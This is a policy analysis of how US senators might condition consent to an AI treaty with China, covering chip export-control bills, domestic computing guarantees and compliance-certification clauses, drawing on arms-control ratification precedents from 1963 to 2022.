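The Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. Exporters of less advanced chips would need a licence for each sale. Before granting licences, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users reach the chips remotely, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*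 (2026), which reprints an announcement of the bill.

The House version copies the procedure for arms sales. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that the department would send proposed licences to Congress, which would have 30 days to block them by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, a chip well below the frontier.

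The Chip Security Act, from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location after they leave the country, and to report any that buyers had diverted or tampered with. A 2025 House text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the rule. A later draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted on-site audits or certificates from American companies that kept control of their own chips.

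U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the most elaborate of the three, covers the machines that make chips. It would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the equipment that countries of concern cannot make for themselves. A machine would qualify if those countries could not make enough of it, at the market leader's quality, to meet 75% of their demand. American exporters would then need a licence to sell or service such equipment anywhere in China, except at existing foreign-owned factories, and officials would have a policy of refusing applications.

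Allied countries that make the equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, would have 150 days to adopt similar controls, or 240 with a waiver. If an ally refused, the United States would impose controls on that country's exports itself, claiming authority over every machine with any American content.

### Who supports the bills

Chip export controls have support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42–0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4281* lists ten Senate sponsors of the MATCH Act, five from each party. They include Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee until January, and Chris Coons, who would probably succeed him. The committee could therefore include a clause protecting export controls in its first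 draft of the resolution of ratification, without waiting for an opponent to propose one.

BillTrack50 lists nine early sponsors of the Chip Security Act, six of them Republicans. Together the two lists name eight Republicans, including Cotton, Banks and Hawley. A president who wanted endorsements from known China hawks would have trouble finding substitutes for them, though in theory he could find the eleven Republican votes he needs elsewhere in the party.

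The bills moved slowly through the Senate. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of Armed Services, included Cotton's bill in a large amendment to the defence bill, but in July the Senate voted only 50–46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* attributes the Democrats' opposition to military action in Iran and the bill's overall cost, so the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on chip controls. Beijing objected to all three measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

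Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. The Bloomberg reporter Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, wrote that the bills had changed little. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, but a late change lets them seek permission. The negotiators had not yet published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland mentions the 18-month ban and curbs on remote access in the AI Overwatch Act, but not whether Congress would get the power to block licences.

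### How a similar bill failed in 2025

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but negotiators can remove individual provisions at the last moment. In 2025 the Senate passed another of Banks's proposals, the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies could. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the final defence bill. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the act.

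Weeks after the GAIN AI Act was dropped, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Most Republicans stayed quiet, according to a Business Times commentary, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Banks says the rule for these sales, published in January 2026, adopted the core principles of his bill.

This history suggests that the bills are limited evidence of how senators would vote on a treaty. Accepting a chip control as part of a huge defence package does not show that a senator would defy his own president to keep it. If Trump asked Republicans to approve a treaty that loosened the controls, some of those who allowed the GAIN AI Act to be dropped would probably agree. The anger at Huang may also fade before any treaty reaches the Senate.

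Even if all 44 Republicans supported him, Trump would need at least 23 Democratic votes, and Democratic leaders have made chip controls one of their main complaints about his China policy.

### Why senators can want both controls and an agreement

On 23 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, Schumer demanded that Trump "draw a hard line" on chips. Roll Call reported that he called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the administration had the most rigorous controls in modern history. That month, seventeen of Schumer's Democratic colleagues asked Trump to negotiate with China on common rules for AI testing.

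These demands are compatible because they concern different dangers. Shared tests would make it less likely that either country releases a system it cannot control. Export controls are meant to keep American systems ahead of Chinese ones. During the Cold War, the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while joining its allies in restricting sales of advanced computers to the Soviets.

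A senator with both aims could vote for a treaty, but only if it left the controls unchanged. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who supports all three bills, came close to stating this as a principle at Schumer's news conference. She said that Congress should set AI export policy through legislation rather than let talks between the administration and China determine it.

The two aims are harder to combine in a limits treaty. If the United States and China both stopped training larger models, American companies would not need better chips to stay ahead in training, and the controls would protect less. But chips also run existing models, including military ones, so a senator who expected China to leave the treaty one day would still want China to have as few chips as possible.

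### The Australia Group condition

The Senate has protected export controls in a treaty before. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars parties from keeping restrictions on the chemical trade that are incompatible with the convention. When the convention came before the Senate in 1997, critics feared that countries such as Iran would use this article to demand an end to the export controls on chemical and biological materials coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal group of states.

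Condition 7 of the Senate's resolution required the president to certify, before ratifying, that nothing in the convention obliged the United States to weaken its export controls. He also had to certify that every member of the Australia Group had promised, at the highest diplomatic level, to maintain its own. Every year since, the president has had to certify that the group's controls remain at least as effective as they were at ratification. A president who cannot do so must consult the Senate about a resolution of continued adherence to the convention.

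The Clinton administration could accept this because it did not require changing the treaty. One of the five conditions the Senate struck would have made ratification depend on the other parties agreeing to rewrite Article XI.

An AI version would be more awkward. The Australia Group's controls apply to many buyers, and most parties to the convention could ignore a clause about them. American chip controls mainly target China, which would be the other principal party to an AI treaty. China would be signing an agreement while the American resolution committed the United States to keeping those controls in place.

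If the yearly certification covered chipmaking equipment, the president would have to vouch for Dutch and Japanese controls as well as American ones. Senators would not find this strange, since the MATCH Act, as introduced, would require an annual certification that sales of listed equipment to China need a licence from the United States or an ally, and that the policy is to refuse those licences.

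### Three possible wordings

No senator appears to have drafted an export-control condition for an AI treaty. The mildest version would follow the first part of the 1997 condition:

> Before depositing the instrument of ratification, the President shall certify that nothing in the treaty obliges the United States to relax its export controls on AI chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

This certification would barely constrain a president if the treaty did not mention export controls. He could still relax them later by choice or as part of an informal understanding with Xi. If the treaty promised China access to chips, though, he could not honestly make the certification, and ratification would stop.

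A stronger version would add the yearly check:

> On January 1 of each year, the President shall certify that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment are no weaker than at ratification. If he cannot, he shall consult the Senate on whether the United States should remain in the treaty.

The president could still relax the controls, but doing so would risk a fight over the treaty itself. If such a clause had been in force in 2025, the decision to allow H200 sales would presumably have prevented the next certification.

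"No weaker" would need a definition, because chips keep improving. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips when Trump allowed its sale, and Nvidia has since begun selling a newer generation, Vera Rubin. If the clause set a fixed performance limit, the chips China could buy would fall further behind every year. If it set a gap of one generation, the president could allow Blackwell sales now and certify that the controls were no weaker.

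The strongest version would give the decision to Congress:

> The President shall not relax any export control on AI chips or chipmaking equipment for a country of concern unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution approving the change.

A 2025 House bill by Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, is a model for this. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the bill would block every shipment of advanced AI chips to China, with narrow exceptions, until both the Commerce Department and Congress approved that shipment.

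A clause keeping chip export controls might not be enforceable if the Senate put it in a resolution of ratification. In 1950 the Senate consented to a treaty with Canada on the Niagara River with a proviso that no American power project could use the water until Congress authorised it. A federal appeals court held in 1957 that the proviso was a domestic matter outside the treaty and therefore not law. The Supreme Court later vacated the judgment because the dispute had become moot, so the question is still open. Senators who wanted to be sure would pass the rule as an ordinary statute before voting on the treaty, which would make it a side payment.

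They would also have to choose between a vote to approve and a vote to disapprove. Under the House version of the AI Overwatch Act, a sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution to stop it, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

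| Rule | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop a relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty creates no duty to relax controls | President may relax them | A new law |
| Yearly certification | President may relax them, then must consult the Senate | A new law, or a credible threat to leave the treaty |
| 30-day review before a licence | Sale goes ahead | Two-thirds of both chambers, if the president vetoes |
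| Approval by Congress | Controls stay | A majority of either chamber, or usually 41 senators |

The last row assumes the Senate's ordinary debate rules apply. In that case, a president who wanted to relax the controls would need a majority in the House and 60 senators to end debate.

### Chips as a lead and as a concession

Supporters of the controls point to China's trouble making advanced chips without the best foreign tools. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, which opposes much of the MATCH Act, industry insiders think only about 40% of the advanced chips that Chinese factories make with older machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Lawfare cites Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who concludes that no policy allowing AI chip sales to China can both be enforceable and protect national security.

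Chip exports to China could easily be large enough to matter to a treaty limiting AI training. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips are not always delivered, but if a tenth of these arrived and worked about as fast as H100s, a well-run training job using them together could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about six hours.

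Export controls are also a way to enforce a treaty. Scher and colleagues would use them against countries that stayed outside the treaty they propose. A government that had dismantled its licensing system could not impose such controls quickly.

On the other side, Huang told the Senate that cutting off China would immediately concede "40-50-60% of the world" to it. He has a commercial interest, but others share part of his argument. Without American competition, the Chinese company Huawei gets a protected home market in which to improve its chips. The broker Bernstein, cited in the Hindustan Times article, estimates that Chinese toolmakers now make more than 25% of chipmaking-tool sales in China, up from less than 10% in 2021.

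In treaty negotiations, China would want something in return for accepting inspections, and access to chips may be the most valuable thing the United States could offer without limiting its own armed forces. That access will lose value as China learns to make its own chips, so a president who waits too long may have little left to offer.

Legal sales could help inspectors, because a chip that a Chinese company buys openly comes with a sales record and, under the Chip Security Act, would have a way to report its location. Inspectors would have neither for smuggled chips or chips made by Huawei. Nvidia and other companies had argued that location tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia now says it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software.

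The United States can punish China for violating the treaty by cutting off chip sales only if it has been selling China chips. If China cannot buy the chips whether or not it complies, the controls give it no reason to comply.

The risk to the United States of offering China chips depends on the treaty. A testing treaty would leave both countries free to train larger models, so extra chips would help China catch up. A limits treaty would bar China from using them for larger training runs, so the offer would be safer, provided that inspectors could tell what the chips were doing. A limits treaty is also harder to verify than a testing treaty.

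### What a president could still offer

A president can now trade away chip export controls largely on his own authority, as Trump showed when he allowed the H200 sales. The Business Times commentary argues that the bills would prevent this by writing the controls into law.

If the defence bill becomes law around the new year and the 18 months start then, the ban on the most advanced chips will last until about the middle of 2028. A president who negotiated a treaty in 2027 could not promise China any Blackwell chips before then. He could still offer licences for H200s, but those might not be worth much. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and said it has stopped selling licensed H200s.

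The MATCH Act would restrict the president for longer. As introduced, it has no expiry date and gives him no power to lift the controls for a country of concern that joins an agreement.

A treaty could in principle override the bills. Since 1888 the Supreme Court has held that when a treaty and a federal statute conflict, the later one prevails, as long as the treaty is self-executing. The Senate could prevent this by declaring that the AI treaty is not self-executing, and senators who had just voted for the chip bills would have a strong reason to do so. The president would then need a new law to keep his promise, and Chinese negotiators would have to weigh the risk that the House, which has no vote on treaties, would refuse to pass it.

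Congress could keep the controls in law and still let the president bargain with them. The MATCH Act already has a suitable mechanism for allies: the Commerce Department may lift American controls on an ally's exports once the ally adopts equivalent ones, and must restore them within 60 days of a finding that the ally has materially weakened its own. A similar exception for a treaty partner might read:

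> The President may suspend this prohibition for a country that he certifies is complying with an AI treaty to which the Senate has consented. He shall restore it within 60 days of finding that the country has materially violated the treaty.

China would then benefit from complying and lose that benefit if it cheated. Senators such as Warren, who do not trust Trump with this decision, would probably insist that Congress also vote on each suspension. That would protect the controls better, but the president could then promise China only that he would ask Congress for a suspension.

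## Guarantees of domestic computing capacity: the record of programmes traded for votes

Chip export controls limit the computing power that China can buy. Many senators would also want a promise that the United States will keep plenty of computing power of its own, particularly if a treaty stopped American companies from training larger models. Presidents have made comparable promises since 1963, when John F. Kennedy agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the open air and promised to keep testing them underground.

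### Kennedy's letter of 1963

The country's military chiefs believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large nuclear weapons, and that the Limited Test Ban Treaty would keep the United States from catching up. They supported the treaty anyway, on the understanding that the government would adopt four safeguards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists them:

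- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

They worried most that "a euphoria in the West" would make Americans and their allies less willing to spend on defence.

In September the Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that the president put his policy in writing. Kennedy replied with eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963). They covered all four safeguards and other concerns, such as whether the treaty would limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in a war. He named no sums, and the letter had no legal force. The Senate consented to the treaty two weeks later.

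The government kept the main promise. Underground testing increased after the treaty, as *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Gerber 2023) notes, and it continued until 1992. The concession that had helped this treaty through the Senate later became an argument against another. In the late 1970s, when officials were considering a ban on all nuclear tests, the military chiefs cited the 1963 safeguards as a reason to keep up an aggressive testing programme, according to a Department of Defense history.

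### Two payments for the Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1997 senators wrote a defence programme into the resolution of ratification for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States would give up the option of retaliating with chemical weapons by joining, so senators wanted its troops to have better protection against them. Condition 11 required the secretary of defence to make sure that American forces could fight in contaminated areas. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced the resolution although he opposed the convention.

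The U.S. Senate set no budget for this, but it required yearly reports and insisted that a general oversee the Army Chemical School. Although the condition concerned national defence, it also favoured a local employer by urging the army, in non-binding language, to keep a training centre in Alabama open until the replacement in Missouri was working.

The administration seems to have formally met the condition. Clinton sent Congress a report in February 1998, which the White House's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Defense* (1998) describes as a response to condition 11. GAO's *Chemical and Biological Defense* (2000), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that the programme's annual funding rose from $388 million in 1996 to $791 million in 2000. But the increase can't be credited to the condition alone, because a Pentagon review already under way in early 1997 also recommended more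 spending. In later testimony, GAO still found serious problems with equipment and training.

Helms also wanted to abolish three foreign affairs agencies and move their work into the State Department, a goal he had pursued since 1995 and which had little to do with chemical weapons. Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997) reported that he threatened to block the convention unless the administration found a way to reorganise the agencies. On 17 April 1997 Senate leaders announced that they would schedule a debate on the convention. The next day the White House announced that two of the agencies would merge into the State Department.

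A White House adviser called the timing "only coincidence". In the White House's *Remarks by the President in Press Availability* (1997), Clinton said there was no linkage and that he didn't expect Helms to vote for the convention. Helms's spokesman called the plan "a huge victory" and said his side had "conceded nothing on chemical weapons". Helms voted against the convention a week later.

Clinton's concession had in effect secured a debate on the convention, not a vote for it. The concession also took a long time to deliver. *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress* (Epstein, Nowels and Hildreth, 1998) describes how the bill stalled in a dispute over abortion and foreign family planning programmes. Congress enacted the merger in October 1998. One of the two agencies it closed was the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had worked on agreements like the convention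 since 1961.

A committee chairman who dislikes an AI treaty could use the same tactic and ask for a favour in return for a hearing, such as the creation of an agency to test AI models or the closure of an existing one.

### The safeguards that failed in 1999

Clinton set out six safeguards for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1995, before negotiators finished the text. Four resembled Kennedy's: a programme to maintain the weapons, modern laboratories, the ability to resume testing, and better monitoring. He also promised better intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes, and said he would be prepared to leave the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. The safeguards helped him keep the military chiefs' support, but the Senate rejected the treaty.

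Part of the reason may be that the main safeguard was less convincing than Kennedy's. Under the 1963 treaty, scientists could still test weapons underground. The treaty voted on in 1999 would have banned every nuclear explosion, so the laboratories would have had to check ageing warheads with computer simulations and smaller experiments. It would have taken years to show that this "stockpile stewardship" worked. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, voted no partly because he doubted that the country could maintain its arsenal under the treaty.

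Opponents of the test ban kept the stewardship programme even though they voted against the treaty. The U.S. Senate's *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) still committed the country to the programme eleven years after that vote. Senators have little reason to trade their votes for a programme they expect to get anyway.

A treaty limiting AI would resemble the 1999 treaty more than the 1963 one, because it would ban the activity companies rely on to stay ahead and the president would have to offer an untried substitute.

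### The $85 billion plan of 2010

In December 2009, before New START was complete, all 40 Republican senators and one independent told Barack Obama that the treaty would have to be accompanied by modernisation of the nuclear arsenal, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Obama Bails Out Arms Reduction Treaty by Dramatically Increasing Nuclear Weapons Budgets*. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May, he enclosed a ten-year, $80 billion plan for warheads and the laboratories and factories that maintain them. Linton Brooks, a former head of the agency responsible, said he would "have killed for" the new budget, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

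Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Republicans' main negotiator, wanted more. He denied setting a price, but told reporters in August 2010 that the commitment he sought could cost up to $10 billion extra (*U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START*, The Moscow Times, 2010). According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Obama agreed in November to request another $4.1 billion over five years, which took the ten-year total above $85 billion. Kyl still opposed holding a vote that year.

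Other Republicans accepted the deal. On 16 December four senior members of the Appropriations Committee, two from each party, wrote to Obama supporting both the treaty and the funding, and asked him to put the money in his future budgets. He replied that he would pursue the programmes "for as long as I am President". The Congressional Record's *New START Treaty* (2010) prints both letters and a speech by one of the four, Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, who was unusually open about linking his vote to a programme. He said he would vote for the treaty partly because of the $85 billion plan, since without it the country might be left with "a collection of wet matches".

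Tennessee's two senators, Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker, both voted for New START in 2010. Corker had negotiated alongside Jon Kyl, who voted no. According to the Congressional Record, Corker said he could call the treaty the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010". The Senate's condition 13 required the president to certify that he intended to speed up the design of two buildings, one of them a uranium plant in Tennessee, and request full funding for them. The plant can't have made either Tennessee senator less likely to vote yes, though neither vote necessarily depended on it.

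The headline figure overstates what Obama paid, because the government would have spent most of the money without a treaty. Spending was $6.4 billion in 2010, and ten more years at that level would have cost $64 billion, so the plan added about $21–22 billion. Roughly 85% of the increase was for years after the last budget Obama could be sure of proposing. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Republicans and the heads of the nuclear laboratories had noticed this.

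Obama kept the promise only in part. Congress gave the programme less than he requested for 2012. His next budget asked for $7.6 billion instead of the planned $7.9 billion and put off the other building, a plutonium laboratory in New Mexico, for at least five years. In a news report quoted by the conservative campaign group Heritage Action, Kyl accused the administration of breaking faith with Republicans who had backed the treaty. But condition 13 only required Obama to certify his intentions before the treaty took effect, so he could change them later without breaching the condition.

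Condition 9 went a little further. If funding fell short of the plan, the president had 60 days to tell Congress how he would make up the shortfall and whether the United States should stay in the treaty, but he did not have to find the money or withdraw.

### AI programmes that senators might ask for

No senator seems to have named a programme they would want in return for supporting an AI treaty. The earlier bargains suggest some programmes that senators might ask for, but these would suit one of the two kinds of treaty better than the other.

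| Programme | With a testing treaty | With a limits treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal data centres and research computing | Compatible | Compatible if inspectors can monitor them and users stay below the cap |
| Faster power and building permits | Compatible | Compatible, but the extra chips would make a sudden breakout faster |
| Chip factories | Compatible | Compatible if inspectors can track every chip produced |
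| Security for model weights | Compatible | Compatible, and useful for enforcing the cap |
| Defensive AI, such as tools that find and fix software flaws | Compatible | Compatible if it uses existing or small models |
| Readiness to resume large training runs | Unnecessary, because training continues | Stored chips and data are compatible; research to keep methods current is not |

The hardest guarantee to provide is readiness to resume training, although it has the best precedent. After the 1963 test ban, weapons scientists could keep up their skills by testing underground. The MIRI draft would bar AI researchers from improving general methods, so a readiness team could maintain chips, code and data while its knowledge went out of date. If senators insisted on an exception for this research, China would want one too, and better algorithms would soon weaken the cap for both countries.

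New data centres have a different drawback, which is that China would presumably want the same capacity at home. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's cap within hours, and in about 23 days it could finish a training run a hundred times the cap. That would reassure a senator who expects China to cheat, but a Chinese negotiator would see that the United States could leave the treaty and have a much more powerful model within a month.

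Security for model weights looks like the safest offer. It would reduce the risk that a model leaks through inspections or that hackers steal it, and it would not help anyone train a larger model.

### Why permits may count for more than money

Federal money alone is unlikely to win over large companies that oppose a treaty. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate they spend $85 billion, the entire cost of Obama's ten-year plan, in about six weeks. A federal computing programme of $10 billion a year would add 1.4% to their total. That sum would matter to university researchers and national laboratories, and it might matter to a senator with a laboratory in his state.

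Companies have more trouble getting electricity and permission to build. A limits treaty would give them another problem, because they would have bought huge numbers of chips without knowing what they could lawfully do with them. Congress could address this with a law on permitted uses:

> No rule implementing the treaty shall prevent the operator of a declared data centre from running existing models, or from training new ones below the treaty's approval threshold.

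This would cost the Treasury almost nothing, and it might protect far more investment than any subsidy Congress would consider. Companies would prefer a fixed threshold written in, but negotiators should resist that because they might need to lower the threshold as algorithms improve.

Faster permits are harder to promise. Congress can shorten federal environmental reviews and open federal land to data centres, but local governments control most zoning and state regulators oversee much of the electricity supply, so a firm guarantee might mean overriding them.

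A permit law could lose votes, because many people who live near proposed data centres fear higher electricity bills, noise and heavy water use. In December 2025, Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. He has also argued more openly for a limits treaty than any other senator, so a permit law could put at risk a vote the president had taken for granted. Other Democrats have just promised voters lower costs and would not want to explain a rise in electricity prices. Republicans from rural areas may hear the same complaints.

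A president could limit the damage by using federal sites, or by making data-centre owners pay for their own power plants and grid connections. The companies would get a less generous deal, but senators could defend it to their voters.

### Whether to pay before the vote

A ten-year spending promise depends on at least five Congresses. Each can repeal its predecessors' laws, and most programmes need new money every year. Obama allowed for this when he wrote to the Senate about missile defence in 2010, promising to continue it "as long as the Congress provides the necessary funding".

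Senators who remember what happened to the New START plan may therefore want the funding or legislation in place before they consent. Kyl wanted Congress to appropriate the extra funds, and that September it provided a first increase of about $600 million in a stopgap spending law. *START Follow-On Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Senate should withhold consent until modernisation had made enough progress. Kyl also proposed that the president certify, before the treaty took effect, that he would send yearly updates of the plan with details on missiles, bombers and submarines (Congressional Record, 2010). The final version of condition 9 did not include this certification.

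Paying first exposes the president to the opposite risk, that senators will take the programme and vote no, as Helms did. One solution is to pass the law before the vote but delay its effect:

> This Act takes effect on the day the President deposits the instrument of ratification for the AI treaty.

Both sides would then have some protection. Senators would know exactly what they were getting, and nobody would get it if the treaty failed.

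A spending programme ends if Congress does nothing, but a law on permits or permitted uses stays in force until Congress repeals it, which takes majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. A company planning a data centre that will run for decades therefore has another reason to prefer the law.

Congress can make spending harder to cancel by letting agencies sign long contracts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after a new law broke its agreements with several savings banks. If an agency contracted for ten years of computing and a later Congress cut the funds, the supplier could similarly claim damages. The government might still end up without the computing, but cancelling would save it less money.

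### Whether the payments defeat the treaty

Some arms control supporters think the harm from these bargains outweighs the benefit of the treaties. Nuclear Watch New Mexico objected that Obama was rescuing an arms reduction treaty by spending much more on nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, argues that the 1963 treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

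The treaties still achieved a good deal. The same researchers call the 1963 treaty a significant success for public health because it ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and restored inspections that had stopped a year earlier. Some of the weapons spending would also have happened without a treaty. Robert Gates, Obama's defence secretary, had argued that the United States could not safely shrink its stockpile without testing or modernising its weapons. Alexander's speech suggests that the plan did win votes, and New START passed with only six to spare.

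For a testing treaty, supporters of such payments have the better argument. More data centres might speed up competition between the two countries, but they would not stop either from testing its models or reporting incidents.

The objection is much stronger for a limits treaty, because its purpose is to stop AI from becoming more capable. Its supporters could offer better security and a clear list of permitted uses without much harm to that purpose. If they also had to promise a research programme to keep the country ready for larger training runs, they would be supporting the progress the treaty was meant to prevent in order to win votes.

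## Certifying China's compliance, and the right to withdraw: how earlier clauses worked

Senators who expect China to cheat would want the president to certify that it is complying, and would want a right to withdraw from the treaty if he could not. Earlier agreements contain clauses of both kinds, and there is now a record of how most of them worked.

### What presidents had to report about other countries

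Condition 10 of the U.S. Senate's 1997 consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention required the president to report every January on other countries' compliance. He had to certify, country by country, which states on an intelligence watch list were complying. If he could not certify a country, he had to describe the problem, judge its military significance and say what the United States had done about it. A country that dropped off the watch list stayed in the report until he had certified it two years in a row.

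The Senate wanted compliance "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments", but a failed certification had no automatic consequence. Under Condition 13, if a violation threatened national security, the president had to consult the Senate, seek a challenge inspection and a high-level meeting, and apply any sanctions that the law required. If the violation lasted more than a year, he had to ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued membership. The condition does not specify what happens if the Senate refuses.

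These clauses have placed little burden on presidents. By 2022 the State Department was reporting that it could not certify China's compliance, because of concerns about Chinese research on toxins and drug-based agents. It had also found Russia, Syria and Iran in violation, yet the United States stayed in the convention.

Three of the five conditions that the Senate struck in 1997 would have been much harder to meet, because the president would have had to certify that they were met before ratifying. The Congressional Record (1997) prints their text. Condition 29 required him to certify that Russia had ratified the convention and was complying with it. Condition 30 required him to certify that China, Iran, North Korea and several other countries had joined. Condition 33 required him to certify that compliance was "effectively verifiable", meaning that the intelligence agencies had a high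 degree of confidence that they could detect one metric ton of chemical agent within a year.

The convention was due to take effect five days after the vote. According to the Congressional Record, one speaker warned that the president could not make the certifications by then, "if ever". Russia ratified only that autumn and North Korea has never joined, so the United States would still be outside the convention if condition 30 had been in force.

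Condition 33 had a different problem. James Woolsey, then director of central intelligence, had testified that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. The Heritage Foundation cited his testimony to argue against the convention. In the Congressional Record, a supporter of the convention called the condition "strictly a killer condition".

When the Senate consented to New START in 2010, it set conditions that a president could meet. If he determined that Russia was violating the treaty in a way that threatened national security, he had to consult the Senate, seek a high-level meeting and report on whether the treaty still served American interests. He also had to certify every year that the treaty's inspections and America's own satellites and other monitoring were together good enough to check Russian compliance and give timely warning of a breakout.

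Russia stopped allowing New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February. The United States declared Russia in violation and began withholding some of its own data, but it did not withdraw. The treaty formally remained in force for another three years, without most of its verification, until it expired in February 2026. Senators who remember this may worry more that an AI treaty would stay in force after inspections had stopped than that a violation would end it too quickly.

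### Two unanimous votes on China's duties

Senators have also objected to treaties that require less of China than of the United States. In July 1997 they passed a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, on the climate agreement that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. Voteview's roll-call database records the vote as 95–0 (*105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*). The resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions unless developing countries, including China, accepted scheduled limits in the same period.

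The resolution was not binding. Negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol without limits for developing countries, and the Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. The vote illustrates Putnam's point that an expected defeat can stop an agreement without a formal decision.

The Senate returned to the subject in 2022, when it considered the Kigali Amendment on coolant gases. The amendment is part of the Montreal Protocol, which classes China as a developing country and gives such countries later deadlines and money from a common fund. Senators voted 96–0 to amend the resolution of ratification. The final resolution declares that China "is not a developing country" and that the United Nations should not treat it as one (Capito 2022, *Treaty Document No. 117-1*).

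The declaration did not change China's duties. As a condition, the resolution also required the secretary of state to propose, before a set meeting of the parties, removing China from the protocol's list of developing countries. The United States made the proposal in 2023, which was enough to meet the condition. According to *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) from IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, China asked at the meeting for the proposal to be deleted from the agenda, and the chair kept the item in brackets while the two sides talked informally. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Forcing the UN's Hand on China*, written by opponents of the Kigali Amendment, reported no progress afterwards.

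A unanimous vote for such a clause doesn't show that senators support the treaty. All 27 senators who voted against the Kigali Amendment had just voted for the language on China. The Competitive Enterprise Institute names the provision after two of them, Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Mike Lee of Utah.

An AI version could pass before negotiators had even begun to write a treaty, because a resolution of this kind needs only a simple majority:

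> The Senate declares that the United States should not accept any limit on AI training that does not bind China equally and from the same date.

This would not harm a treaty that set one cap for both countries. It would cause trouble if China asked for extra time to declare its data centres, or for a larger chip allowance because its chips are slower. American negotiators could not easily agree to either request after a vote of 95–0.

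### The Iran law

The best test of repeated certification comes from an agreement that was not a treaty. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Obama did not seek the Senate's consent, and Congress responded with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed by 98–1. The act gave Congress time to reject the deal. It also required the president to certify every 90 days that:

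- Iran was fully and verifiably implementing the agreement
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had cured it
- Iran had done nothing that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme
- suspending sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done, and vital to American national security.

If the president did not certify all this, Congress had 60 days to start restoring sanctions under a fast procedure that ruled out a filibuster.

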